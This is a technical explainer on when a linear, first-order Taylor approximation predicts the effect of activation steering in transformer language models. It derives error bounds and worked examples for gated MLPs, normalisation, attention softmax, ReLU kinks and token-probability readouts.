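# When a linear approximation predicts the effect of activation steering

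## What does it mean to treat a steered model as linear?

Activation steering changes a language model's output by adding a vector to the model's internal state while it runs. The weights and the prompt stay the same. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues described an early version of the method in *Activation Addition*. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, subtracted the internal values for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued the sentence "I hate you because". Steering changed the continuation from an insult to a declaration of love.

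Many steering methods, and many explanations of why steering works, assume that the effect is proportional to the amount added, so doubling the vector doubles the effect. Language models are nonlinear, but a smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range. The assumption therefore depends on whether the added vector is small enough for this approximation to hold.

The approximation saves work. *Transformer Field Theory* (Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez, 2026) uses it to predict the effects of interventions from derivatives instead of running each intervention. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare steering with changes to the weights. If each steering vector contributes in proportion to its strength, one can also add vectors to target several behaviours at once, as in *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues,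 2026).

### Hidden states, pushes and readouts

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, turns each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The hidden state, h, is the vector for one token at one layer; many papers call it the residual-stream activation. It has 1,600 coordinates in GPT-2-XL, the model Turner and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

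Additive steering replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector, the number α is the steering strength, and αv is the push, also written Δh. Turner and colleagues report that typical strengths for their method are between 3 and 15 in absolute value. The length of the push is |α| times the length of v, so a strength of 3 with a long vector can move the hidden state further than a strength of 15 with a short one.

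Asking whether the response is linear requires choosing a readout, f(h), the quantity whose change we want to predict. It may be a later hidden state, a loss, a probability, or a logit, which is the score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez use the difference between two logits. The function f includes every layer between the steered hidden state and the readout, with the rest of the prompt held fixed, so changing the prompt changes f.

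### The first-order prediction and what it costs

The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of first derivatives of the readout with respect to h. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which component i of the readout changes with coordinate j of h. Multiplying J by v gives the directional derivative Jv, the rate at which the readout changes with α at α = 0. For a scalar readout such as one logit, J is a single row (the gradient) and Jv is the inner product of that row with v. The first-order prediction for the steered model is f(h) + αJv.

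The Jacobian from one hidden state of GPT-2-XL to another has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, about 2.6 million, and there is a separate Jacobian for each choice of layers and tokens. Automatic differentiation, which finds a program's derivatives by applying the chain rule to each of its operations, can compute Jv without building the full matrix.

In forward mode, the program computes each intermediate value along with the rate at which that value changes along v. A single forward run therefore yields both f(h) and Jv, as *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) explains. Starting the run from a single coordinate direction instead of v yields one column of J, so computing the whole matrix takes one run per coordinate, as the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains. Reverse mode, which includes the backpropagation used in training, starts at the readout and works backwards.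 For a scalar readout, one backward pass gives the entire gradient. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the inner product of this gradient with any v then gives the directional derivative along v. Reverse mode is therefore better suited to one logit and a thousand candidate steering vectors, although it uses more memory, while forward mode is better suited to one steering vector and a readout with many components.

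### How wrong the prediction can be

Taylor's theorem bounds the error:

f(h + αv) = f(h) + αJv + R(α), where ‖R(α)‖ ≤ ½Kα²‖v‖².

R(α) is the remainder, the true response minus the first-order prediction. The constant K is an upper limit on the second derivative along the straight segment from h to h + αv. For a scalar readout, K can be the largest size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, on that segment. For a readout with several components, K limits how fast the Jacobian J changes, so moving the hidden state a distance d along the segment changes J by at most Kd. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) gives a short proof of the scalar case, and *Majorization-Minimization-Based Levenberg–Marquardt Method for Constrained Nonlinear Least Squares* (2020) gives the version for vectors.

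At the start of the segment, the prediction has exactly the right slope. At strength s, the hidden state has moved a distance s‖v‖ and the Jacobian has changed by at most Ks‖v‖, so the slope along v is off by at most Ks‖v‖². Integrating this slope error from s = 0 to s = α gives the bound, ½Kα²‖v‖².

How much an error matters depends on the size of the effect it distorts. The relative linearity error is therefore the size of the remainder divided by the size of the first-order prediction αJv, and it is at most ½Kα‖v‖² / ‖Jv‖. Because one factor of α cancels in the division, halving α quarters the bound on the remainder but only halves the bound on the relative error. The errors themselves follow the same pattern once α is small enough for the second-order term to dominate the higher-order terms. If the readout hardly responds to v at first order, ‖Jv‖ is close to zero, and the relative error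 can be large even when αv is small and the readout is only slightly curved.

The linear range is the set of strengths at which the relative linearity error stays below a stated tolerance, so it is undefined without one. For a tolerance ε, the bound guarantees that the range extends at least to α = 2ε‖Jv‖ / (K‖v‖²).

Using that formula requires a value for K, which O(·) notation does not provide. Adila and colleagues expand the response of one transformer block to a push and write the neglected terms as O(‖Δh‖²). They correctly conclude that keeping the push small preserves the approximation, but the notation means only that the remainder is at most C‖Δh‖² for some unspecified constant C whenever the push is shorter than some unspecified length. Suppose v has length 1, the readout's slope along v is 1, and the tolerance is 10%. Two functions can both have a remainder of O(‖Δh‖²), yet the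 bound guarantees linearity up to a strength of 20 for the one with K = 0.01 and only up to 0.002 for the one with K = 100.

Kunda and colleagues do write out the constant. They expand in the strengths of several fine-tuned weight changes rather than in a push on h, but their bound has the same form: half the squared length of the vector of strengths, times a sum of the largest Hessian norms along the segment. Those maxima are hard to compute in a large model, and their method, which builds on the bound, penalizes approximations of them that take less computation.

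### A worked example

The function tanh(x) rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. Let the "hidden state" be the single number x = 0.5 and the steering vector be v = 1. The starting value is tanh(0.5) = 0.4621 and the slope there is 1 − 0.4621² = 0.7864, so the linear prediction for the output after adding αv to x is 0.4621 + 0.7864α.

| Push α | Exact value | First-order prediction | Remainder | Relative linearity error |
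|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5370 | 0.5408 | −0.0037 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.6044 | 0.6194 | −0.0150 | 9.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.9051 | 1.2486 | −0.3434 | 43.7% |

Going from 0.2 to 0.1 divides the remainder by about four and the relative error by about two. At 1.0 the prediction is 1.2486, which is impossible because tanh is always less than 1.

K is easy to find in this toy case because the second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.770 in absolute value. The bound then guarantees a relative error below 10% for pushes up to 0.204, and the true error crosses 10% at about 0.209. These values are close partly because the starting point lies near the most sharply curved part of the function. A push of −1.0 passes through the straighter middle of the S-shaped curve and gives a relative error of 17.5%, while the bound is 49%.

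The S-shape has empirical support. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that behaviour follows a sigmoid, a shifted and rescaled tanh, as the magnitude of a steering vector grows. The effect is roughly linear for magnitudes between −1 and 1 and tapers off outside that range. The units are specific to the vectors in that experiment, so the interval does not carry over to a vector of another length.

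### Three meanings of "linear"

When people call steering linear, they may mean that the response to a push on one input is proportional to α. They may mean that the same Jacobian predicts the effect of a push on any input. Or they may mean that a concept such as truthfulness corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. Taylor's theorem supports only the proportionality in α, and only for small pushes.

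A model's response can be proportional to steering strength at every input even if the inputs don't share a Jacobian. For example, if f(x, y) = xy and we increase x by α, the response is exactly αy at any strength, but the slope, y, differs from one input to the next. Jacobians vary between inputs in real networks too, and *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one must usually recompute the Jacobian at every input because the network as a whole is nonlinear. An error analysis in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) has one term for the variation between Jacobians across pairs of prompts and another for the higher-order Taylor remainder. Reducing the steering strength makes the remainder negligible relative to the first-order effect, but the error from mismatched Jacobians shrinks only in proportion to that effect.

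If a steering vector works on one prompt and fails on the next, that is not evidence against proportionality, because the response could be linear on every prompt with a different slope on each. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studies this kind of failure, in which a vector helps on average but has little effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs.

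In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether one Jacobian can serve many inputs. They took 47 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument, and averaged the Jacobian over eight examples of each. They then checked whether the resulting map, applied to the hidden state of a new subject, gave the same next token as the full model. It did for most subjects in 48% of the relations. For others, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, it failed even though the full model answered correctly. The successes are impressive because moving from one subject to another is not a small change to the hidden state. But the averaged Jacobian underestimated the size of the changes, and the researchers had to multiply it by a constant greater than 1, although Taylor's theorem includes no such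 adjustable constant. A follow-up, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), selects that constant separately for each relation, from values between 0.5 and 5.

Kunda and colleagues also average Jacobians over a dataset, because a fixed steering vector cannot depend on the prompt. Averaging adds error, which they bound separately. This bound grows with the spread of the hidden states in the data and with how quickly the Jacobian changes between them.

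The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. One counterexample to the strong version is that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same.

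We can't infer from any of these versions how a readout responds to a push, or infer from the response whether a version is true. The logits are exactly linear in a push applied just before the matrix that converts the final hidden state into logits, whether or not any human concept has a direction there. Conversely, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* assumes that concepts are directions and derives a curved response, because a steady shift in log-odds produces a sigmoid in probability. One version in the survey by Lee and colleagues does mention steering. It holds that adding a vector can modify a concept, which would be true whether the response is a straight line or flattens out after the first small push.

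## Where do the neglected second-order terms come from?

A transformer block updates each hidden state twice. An attention layer first computes an update from the hidden states of several tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then computes another from a single token's hidden state. Both layers take normalised hidden states as input, and a skip connection adds the original hidden state to each layer's output.

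The additions and weight-matrix multiplications in a transformer block are exactly linear, so they create no remainder of their own. The second-order terms come from the normalisation, the softmax in attention, the activation function in the MLP, and products of two quantities that both depend on the hidden state.

### The gated MLP

Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a gated MLP, which Adila and colleagues write as

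GLU(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h).

In this formula, h is the normalised vector that enters the MLP, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The matrix W_g maps h to the gate inputs a_g = W_g h, and W_u maps it to the values a_u = W_u h. The gates φ(a_g) scale these values, and W_d maps the products back to the size of the hidden state. The activation function φ is usually SiLU, φ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), or the similar GELU. Both are close to zero for very negative z, close to z for large positive z, and smoothly curved in between.

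A push Δh changes the gate inputs by W_gΔh and the values by W_uΔh. Adila and colleagues derive the first-order response

W_d[φ'(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (W_gΔh) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (W_uΔh)].

The first part is the effect of opening or closing the gates while the values stay fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the values while the gates stay fixed. To find what this leaves out, we keep one more term in the expansion of φ:

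φ(a_g + W_gΔh) ≈ φ(a_g) + φ'(a_g) ⊙ (W_gΔh) + ½φ''(a_g) ⊙ (W_gΔh)².

The values need no approximation, because they become exactly a_u + W_uΔh. Multiplying the two expressions and collecting everything quadratic in the push gives the dropped term:

W_d[½φ''(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (W_gΔh)² + φ'(a_g) ⊙ (W_gΔh) ⊙ (W_uΔh)].

The term with φ'' comes from the curvature of the activation function. For SiLU, |φ''| never exceeds 0.5, so in each hidden unit this term is at most |a_u|/4 times the squared change in the gate input. The term with φ' comes from multiplying the gate by the value. When steering changes both, their product includes one change multiplied by the other, even if φ is linear.

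Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, used the same second derivatives to recover a gated MLP's weights from its outputs. Their exact Hessian contains both parts and no term in which W_u appears twice. A push that changed the values but none of the gates would therefore have an exactly linear effect at any size. Such pushes are hard to find because W_g usually has several times as many rows as columns, so almost any push changes some of the gates.

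Setting φ(z) = z isolates the multiplication. The layer becomes W_d(W_g h ⊙ W_u h), its φ'' part disappears, and the remainder is exactly W_d[(W_gΔh) ⊙ (W_uΔh)]. According to *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025), these "bilinear" layers perform about as well as gated layers with a nonlinear φ. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes each output of such a layer by a matrix of interactions between pairs of inputs. This matrix gives the output's curvature. It doesn't depend on h, as the curvature would with SiLU or GELU, so one can calculate it once from the weights and use it for every prompt.

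A single hidden unit with SiLU, a gate input of 1 and a value of 2 illustrates the relative size of the two parts. If a push raises both the gate input and the value by 0.2, the product SiLU(gate input) × value rises from 1.462 to 2.029, a change of 0.567. The first-order prediction is 0.517, so the relative linearity error is 9.6%. The multiplication contributes 0.037 to the second-order term, and the curvature of SiLU contributes 0.012. If the push raises the gate input by 0.2 but lowers the value by 0.2, the multiplication's contribution changes sign and the first-order prediction is too high, with a relative linearity error of 12.0%. An MLP has thousands of hidden units with different signs, and their remainders can partly cancel when W_d adds them up.

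If a push keeps raising a gate input and its value together, the unit's output eventually grows with the square of the push, whereas tanh flattens out. But in a transformer, the normalisation in front of the MLP limits how far the push can move the MLP's input.

### Normalisation

RMSNorm, the usual normalisation in these models, rescales the hidden state to a fixed length. Leaving aside a set of learned gains that multiply the coordinates afterwards, it is

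N(h) = √d · h/‖h‖,

where d is the number of coordinates. *Transforming Rank* (2026) gives its Jacobian as (√d/‖h‖)(I − ĥĥᵀ), where ĥ is the unit vector along h. The factor √d/‖h‖ divides the push by the scale of the hidden state, and the factor I − ĥĥᵀ removes the part of the push that points along h.

Consider a push at right angles to h. Let û be the unit vector in its direction and t the relative push, the length of the push divided by the length of h. The true result and the first-order prediction are

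true result: √d(ĥ + tû)/√(1 + t²)

first-order prediction: √d(ĥ + tû).

They point in exactly the same direction, but the prediction is too long by a factor of √(1 + t²). The remainder therefore has length √d(√(1 + t²) − 1). Dividing this by √d·t, the length of the predicted change, gives the relative linearity error

(√(1 + t²) − 1)/t.

For small t, this is approximately t/2. For a readout that depends only on the component along the push, the error is 1 − 1/√(1 + t²), shown in the last column of the table.

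| Relative push t | Angle through which the hidden state turns | Relative linearity error | Error in the component along the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 11.3° | 9.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 23.6% | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 45.0° | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| 2.0 | 63.4° | 61.8% | 55.3% |

The last two columns differ because the second-order error lies entirely along h. As the hidden state turns towards û at fixed length, its component along ĥ shrinks, but a first-order prediction leaves that component unchanged.

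Solving for t shows that a perpendicular push stays within a tolerance ε up to t = 2ε/(1 − ε²), or about 0.20 for a tolerance of 10%. This linear range doesn't depend on d or on the model's weights.

The steering strength α enters this calculation only through t = |α|‖v‖/‖h‖. A push of length 10 has a relative linearity error of 5% if the hidden state has length 100 and 41% if the hidden state has length 10. We can't tell which case we are in from α and the length of v alone. This fits the report in *Angular Steering* (2025) that additive methods need careful tuning because their coefficients are highly sensitive to the length of the activations at each layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales a unit-length steering vector by a fraction of each token's hidden-state length. That fraction is t, so every token gets the same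 relative push.

The ratio also affects the error from the curvature of the layers after the normalisation. A small perpendicular push moves the normalised vector a distance of about √d·t, whatever the original length of h. In the MLP, W_gΔh and W_uΔh are proportional to this movement, so the MLP's second-order term also grows with t². The same reasoning applies to attention, which also takes a normalised vector as input. The size of the error at a given t still depends on the weights and the direction of the push.

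A push exactly along h doesn't change the normalised vector. *Chaos in reason* (2026) makes this point for infinitesimal pushes, and for RMSNorm it holds for pushes of any size that don't reverse h. But the skip connection still carries the longer hidden state forward, so each later update is smaller relative to the hidden state it is added to.

When a push has components both along h and perpendicular to it, the component along h changes the length by which RMSNorm divides the perpendicular component. Suppose the perpendicular component is half the length of h. If the push has no component along h, the first-order prediction has a relative error of 23.6%. The error is 72% if the push also shortens h by half, and 38% if it lengthens h by half. The prediction is the same in all three cases because the Jacobian discards the component along h.

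LayerNorm, an older normalisation, subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. *Chaos in reason* notes that it has the same structure once the vector is mean-centred, so the table also applies to LayerNorm if we compute t from the mean-centred push and the mean-centred hidden state.

In one appendix, Adila and colleagues use the chain rule to include LayerNorm, multiplying the MLP's Jacobian by LayerNorm's. This is correct to first order, but they don't write out LayerNorm's second-order term. Another appendix bounds how far the outputs of LayerNorm, the gated MLP and attention can move when their inputs move by a given distance. LayerNorm's output, for example, moves by at most the input distance divided by the smaller of the two hidden states' standard deviations. Such a bound holds for large pushes too, but it doesn't limit the remainder, because an output can move only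 a little and still follow a strongly curved path.

### Attention

An attention head lets the update at one position depend on other tokens. It computes a query vector q from the hidden state at that position, and a key k_j and a value y_j from the hidden state of each token j that the position can attend to. The score s_j = q·k_j/√d_k, where d_k is the dimension of each key, measures how well key j matches the query. A softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, p_j = exp(s_j)/Σ_i exp(s_i), and the head outputs the weighted average Σ_j p_j y_j.

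Suppose first that steering changes only the query. Each score then changes in exact proportion to the steering strength, at some rate r_j. The logarithm of a weight is

log p_j = s_j − log Σ_i exp(s_i).

Since s_j is linear in the push, all the curvature in the log-weights comes from the logarithm of the sum. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) shows that the Hessian of this term with respect to the query is the attention-weighted covariance of the keys (divided by d_k under the scaling used here). The log-weights therefore curve most along directions in which the keys that currently receive attention differ most.

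For the head's output, differentiating the weights once gives the slope Σ_j p_j(r_j − r̄)y_j. Differentiating again gives the second-order term, which is α² times

½ Σ_j p_j(r_j − r̄)²(y_j − ȳ),

where r̄ and ȳ are the attention-weighted averages of the rates and the values. The slope is large when the keys whose scores rise fastest have values unlike those of the other keys.

A head is saturated when one key has nearly all the weight. For that key, r_j is almost equal to r̄, and for every other key p_j is almost zero, so the slope and the second-order term both nearly vanish. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) discusses the vanishing slope as an obstacle to training. In steering, a large push can still have an effect even when the gradient at h is near zero.

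With two keys, or when only one key's score changes, a key's weight p is a sigmoid function of its score. The slope is p(1 − p) and the second derivative is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). At p = 0.5, the slope is largest and the second derivative is zero, so the linear prediction has an error of only 7.6% when the score rises by 1. The next table starts from a key with a weight of 0.001.

| Rise in the key's score | Exact weight | First-order prediction | Second-order prediction |
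|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 1.0 | 0.0027 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
| 6.9 | 0.4983 | 0.0079 | 0.0316 |
| 10.0 | 0.9566 | 0.0110 | 0.0608 |

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule that a small weight p becomes large only once the score has changed by about log(1/p), which is 6.9 for p = 0.001. When the score rises by 6.9, the weight changes by about 72 times as much as the first-order term predicts, and adding the second-order term still leaves most of the change unexplained. During that rise, the second derivative reaches almost a hundred times its starting value, so estimating the constant K in Taylor's bound from the Hessian at h alone would give a value far too small.

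In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this failure in the language model Pythia-12B. They studied attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation with its value from another prompt. Many queries and keys received low estimates even though actually replacing them had large effects. In many of these cases, the replacement changed an attention weight substantially, as one would expect if saturation were the cause. Recomputing the softmax exactly and using a linear approximation only for the rest of the model removed many of these errors, and required less than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

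How much the softmax's curvature matters for a steering vector depends on whether the vector acts through the attention weights. If the weights stay fixed and only the values y_j change, the head's output is exactly linear in the change to its input. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that steering vectors act mostly through the values. In its own measurements, freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect of replacing a whole hidden state. But when the intervention used a learned direction, the part of its effect that bypassed the intended route ran largely through the attention weights. A learned direction can also reach the score change of log(1/p) where replacing a whole hidden state doesn't. Vectors trained to have a strong effect may therefore be more affected by the softmax's curvature than vectors that average the difference between two sets of prompts, although the measurements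 don't test this directly.

Attention, like the gated MLP, multiplies quantities that both depend on the push. Many steering methods add a vector at every token, so the query and the keys change together, and each attention score gains a term, Δq·Δk_j/√d_k, that is quadratic in the push even before the softmax. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) shows that this query–key term can be nonzero even where the softmax's Hessian is zero, as it is for two keys with equal scores. The change in each attention weight also multiplies any change in the corresponding value, which adds another second-order term.

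### Units with a kink

The derivations so far use second derivatives, which some activation functions don't have everywhere. ReLU, max(0, z), is a straight line on each side of a kink at zero, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. The Hessian of a simple ReLU layer is therefore zero at a typical hidden state, which wrongly suggests that the response is linear at every steering strength.

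In a ReLU layer, W_2 max(0, W_1 h), suppose unit i has input a_i, which changes at rate b_i as the steering strength α rises from zero. If a_i and b_i have opposite signs, the unit reaches its kink at α_i = −a_i/b_i. The layer's response is exactly linear until the first unit reaches its kink. Beyond α_i, the predicted output of unit i is off by |b_i|(α − α_i), because the linear approximation doesn't account for the unit switching on or off. For example, if a unit's input starts at −0.3 and rises at rate 1, the prediction of zero output is exact up to a strength of 0.3. At a strength of 0.5, the output is 0.2, but the prediction is still zero.

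The quadratic bound gives way to a sum over the units that have crossed:

‖R(α)‖ ≤ Σ_i |b_i|(α − α_i)‖w_i‖,

where w_i is the column of W_2 that carries unit i's output. If h lies very close to a kink, α_i is nearly zero, and the unit's error is almost proportional to α. Reducing α then reduces the error and the prediction together, and the relative error improves only once the push is too short to reach the kink. In a wide layer, though, the quadratic pattern tends to return. If the kinks are spread evenly along the path, doubling α doubles both the number of units crossed and their average overshoot, so the bound grows with α². The density of kinks then plays the role of K.

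Shi and Fu describe earlier attacks that exploit these jumps in slope to recover the weights of ReLU networks. The attacks find inputs at which a unit is at its kink and measure how the slope changes across it.

The smooth theory mostly applies to current language models. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that GELU and SiLU have bounded third derivatives, that the softmax is smooth, and that normalisation is smooth except where its input has zero variance. Steering through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, reintroduces kinks because the encoder often uses ReLU or keeps only the largest few values. A gated MLP with a ReLU gate has both kinds of error, because it has kinks and, between them, multiplying the gate by the value still produces a quadratic term.

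### Why the local terms don't give the whole error

The remainder of one MLP reaches a logit only through the layers that follow. For a neuron with input z and activation f(z), followed by a readout M, the chain rule gives the second derivative of M with respect to z as

M'·f''(z) + M''·f'(z)²,

where M' and M'' are the derivatives of the readout with respect to the neuron's activation. The following layers scale the neuron's own curvature by their slope M' and add curvature of their own. How these contributions build up through many layers is a separate question, but even a single neuron's bend can't tell us the total error without M' and M''.

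Zhang and Wang measured how much the local and total curvature can differ. They replaced activations with their values from altered prompts, took the log-probability of the correct next token as the readout, and compared the readout's second derivative (the total curvature) with f''(z) alone (the local curvature). Across three model families, the total curvature was between 2 and 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Adding ½f''(z) times the squared change as a correction produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They conclude that the dominant error comes from the network's downstream response.

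The measurements show that f''(z) is useless on its own as a correction. They are weaker evidence that local curvature is unimportant, because the local correction leaves out the factor M', so part of the mismatch may come from comparing quantities on different scales. Another result from the same paper suggests that local curvature does matter. Correcting with the full second-order term reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons changed before their activation function, but by only 2–7% for neurons changed just after it. Both changes pass through the same later layers, but only the first also passes through the neuron's activation function.

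### Matching steering to fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues derived their first-order expansion to find out when steering can imitate fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. They also expanded the gated MLP in small changes to W_g, W_u and W_d. This expansion has the same gate and value parts as the steering expansion, except that (ΔW_g)h replaces W_gΔh and (ΔW_u)h replaces W_uΔh. It also has one extra term, (ΔW_d)m, where m is the vector of gated products that W_d multiplies.

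A push before the MLP produces no term matching that extra term, but a push added to the MLP's output can supply it directly. They therefore conclude that steering after the MLP can reproduce fine-tuning updates that steering before it can't. Steering after the MLP also helps linearity, because the push never passes through that MLP's gates.

They then moved the site again, to the end of the block, after the skip connection has joined the MLP's output. There, the push can depend on everything the block passes on, whereas a push computed from the MLP's output alone can't use what the skip connection carries, including the result of attention. In the Llama model they examined, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the whole block's output, depending on the layer.

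Their method trains a small module at every layer that computes the push from the current hidden state, so it differs from one input to the next. On six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and long-context processing, with four models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, its average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning while training at most 0.04% as many parameters. On Llama-3.2-1B the average gap was 0.2 points, compared with 2.2 for LoRA, which trains low-rank changes to the weights, and 6.5 for ReFT, an earlier method that trains low-rank changes to the hidden state. A version that learns single steering vectors, the closest to additive steering, fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short of full fine-tuning, depending on the model.

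These results strongly support the choice of site, but they are much weaker evidence for the linear approximation that motivated it. Training backpropagates through the real, nonlinear model, so a module can learn a useful push whether or not the model responds in proportion to it. The expansion also describes a push on the input of one MLP, whereas a push at the end of a block passes through the normalisation, attention and MLP of every later block.

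Adila and colleagues tested whether the first-order analysis holds in practice by comparing modules that compute the push as a linear function of h with modules that include an activation function. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. The two kinds of module performed about equally well in models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, which the researchers took as support for the analysis. But the experiment varied how the push depends on h, and the approximation is about how the model's output depends on the push. A module that is linear in h can still produce a push large enough to take the rest of the model far outside the range where it is approximately linear.

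None of the paper's experiments measures the remainder or tracks how the error changes with the size of the push. The appendix suggests keeping the push small with small intervention scales or regularisers (penalties that discourage large changes during training), but the steering modules were trained without weight decay, a standard regulariser. The paper lists as a limitation that the link between steering and fine-tuning may break when perturbations are large. The only size it reports for the trained modules is the norm of one matrix, which ranges from 0.8 to 1.4 across layers when modules and weights are trained jointly. Without the lengths of the pushes and of the hidden states, we can't calculate the relative push or place the modules in the normalisation table above.

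## Does the answer depend on which output is predicted?

Suppose we add the steering vector after the final normalisation, just before the output matrix W. The logits become Wh + αWv, which is exactly linear in α, but the probabilities are still nonlinear in α because they are the softmax of the logits.

Let M(z) be the change in the logit of token z per unit of steering strength, which is the entry of Wv for that token. If the unsteered model gives z the probability p(z), the steered model gives it

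p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ_z' p(z') exp(αM(z')).

Differentiating at α = 0 gives

first derivative: p(z)(M(z) − E[M])

second derivative: p(z)[(M(z) − E[M])² − Var(M)],

where E[M] and Var(M) are the mean and variance of M over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by p. A token's probability therefore rises at first only if steering raises its logit by more than the average. If every logit rises by the same amount, no probability changes.

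### One push, several readouts

If two tokens are equally likely and steering raises one's logit by α and lowers the other's by α, the gap between the logits becomes 2α. The table gives values for the token that steering favours.

| Strength α | Logit gap | Probability, first-order | Probability, exact | Relative linearity error, probability | Relative linearity error, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
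| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 7.6% | 24.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 23.8% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 51.8% | 66.3% |

For a tolerance of 10%, the linear range ends at a strength of about 0.20 for the log-probability and about 0.58 for the probability, and it never ends for the logit gap. The probability has a longer linear range than its logarithm here because its second derivative is zero at zero strength, as it is for an attention weight of 0.5. The second derivative of the log-probability is −Var(M), which is negative unless steering changes all the logits equally.

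The logit gap between two tokens is also their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* derives a steady shift in log-odds for concepts, which is the same whatever the hidden state was before steering. The change in probability still depends on the starting point. A shift of 1 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.01 to only 0.027.

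With three tokens, a probability can even reverse direction. Suppose the three are equally likely and M is 0, 2 and 3.

| Strength α | Token with M = 2, exact | Token with M = 2, first-order | Token with M = 3, exact | Token with M = 3, first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.346 | 0.356 | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| 0.5 | 0.331 | 0.389 | 0.547 | 0.556 |
| 1.0 | 0.259 | 0.444 | 0.705 | 0.778 |

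At the start, the average of M is 5/3, so the token with M = 2 is slightly above average and its probability rises. The average also rises as the token with M = 3 gains probability. It reaches 2 at a strength of (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23, and beyond that the middle token loses probability even though its logit keeps rising. At a strength of 0.5, the first-order prediction of the change in probability has the wrong sign for the middle token but a relative error of only 4% for the top token.

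The middle token is hard to predict because its first derivative is small. To second order, a token's relative linearity error is

½|α| · |(M(z) − E[M])² − Var(M)| / |M(z) − E[M]|,

which grows without limit as M(z) approaches the average. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens will usually contain many tokens close to the average, so no single linear range covers all the probabilities in a next-token distribution.

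### Token probabilities and concepts in real models

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, built a theory on this formula. Their model treats each context's hidden state as a vector that training can place anywhere, and multiplies it by W to get the logits. It has no attention, MLP or normalisation, so steering it is exactly the push considered above. The steering vector is the average hidden state over contexts that express a target concept minus the average over contexts that don't.

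They assume that concepts are non-overlapping sets of tokens and that every context contains tokens from only one concept. Each token has one fixed probability after contexts from its own concept and a lower fixed probability after all other contexts. They also assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in its data perfectly. M(z) is then the average log-probability of z over the first group of contexts minus its average over the second. It is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

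Under these assumptions, almost every token's probability follows a "bump", rising with α to a single peak and then falling. The exceptions are the tokens with the largest M, whose probabilities always rise, and those with the smallest M, whose probabilities always fall. Each token peaks at the strength where the average of M equals its own M, as in the three-token example. Tokens outside the target concept therefore peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it, and some of those outside it peak at negative strengths. The position of a peak also depends on the context, so the same strength may be below a token's peak on one prompt and above it on another.

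Adding up the probabilities of all the tokens in the target concept removes the reversal. The total always rises with α, along a tanh curve whose horizontal axis may be stretched unevenly. If the tokens with M = 2 and M = 3 in the example form the target concept, their total probability goes from 0.667 to 0.768, 0.878 and 0.965 as the strength goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 1. A concept that contains no token with the largest or smallest M eventually vanishes from the output. (The discussion beside the theorem describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but the formula gives a probability of zero.)

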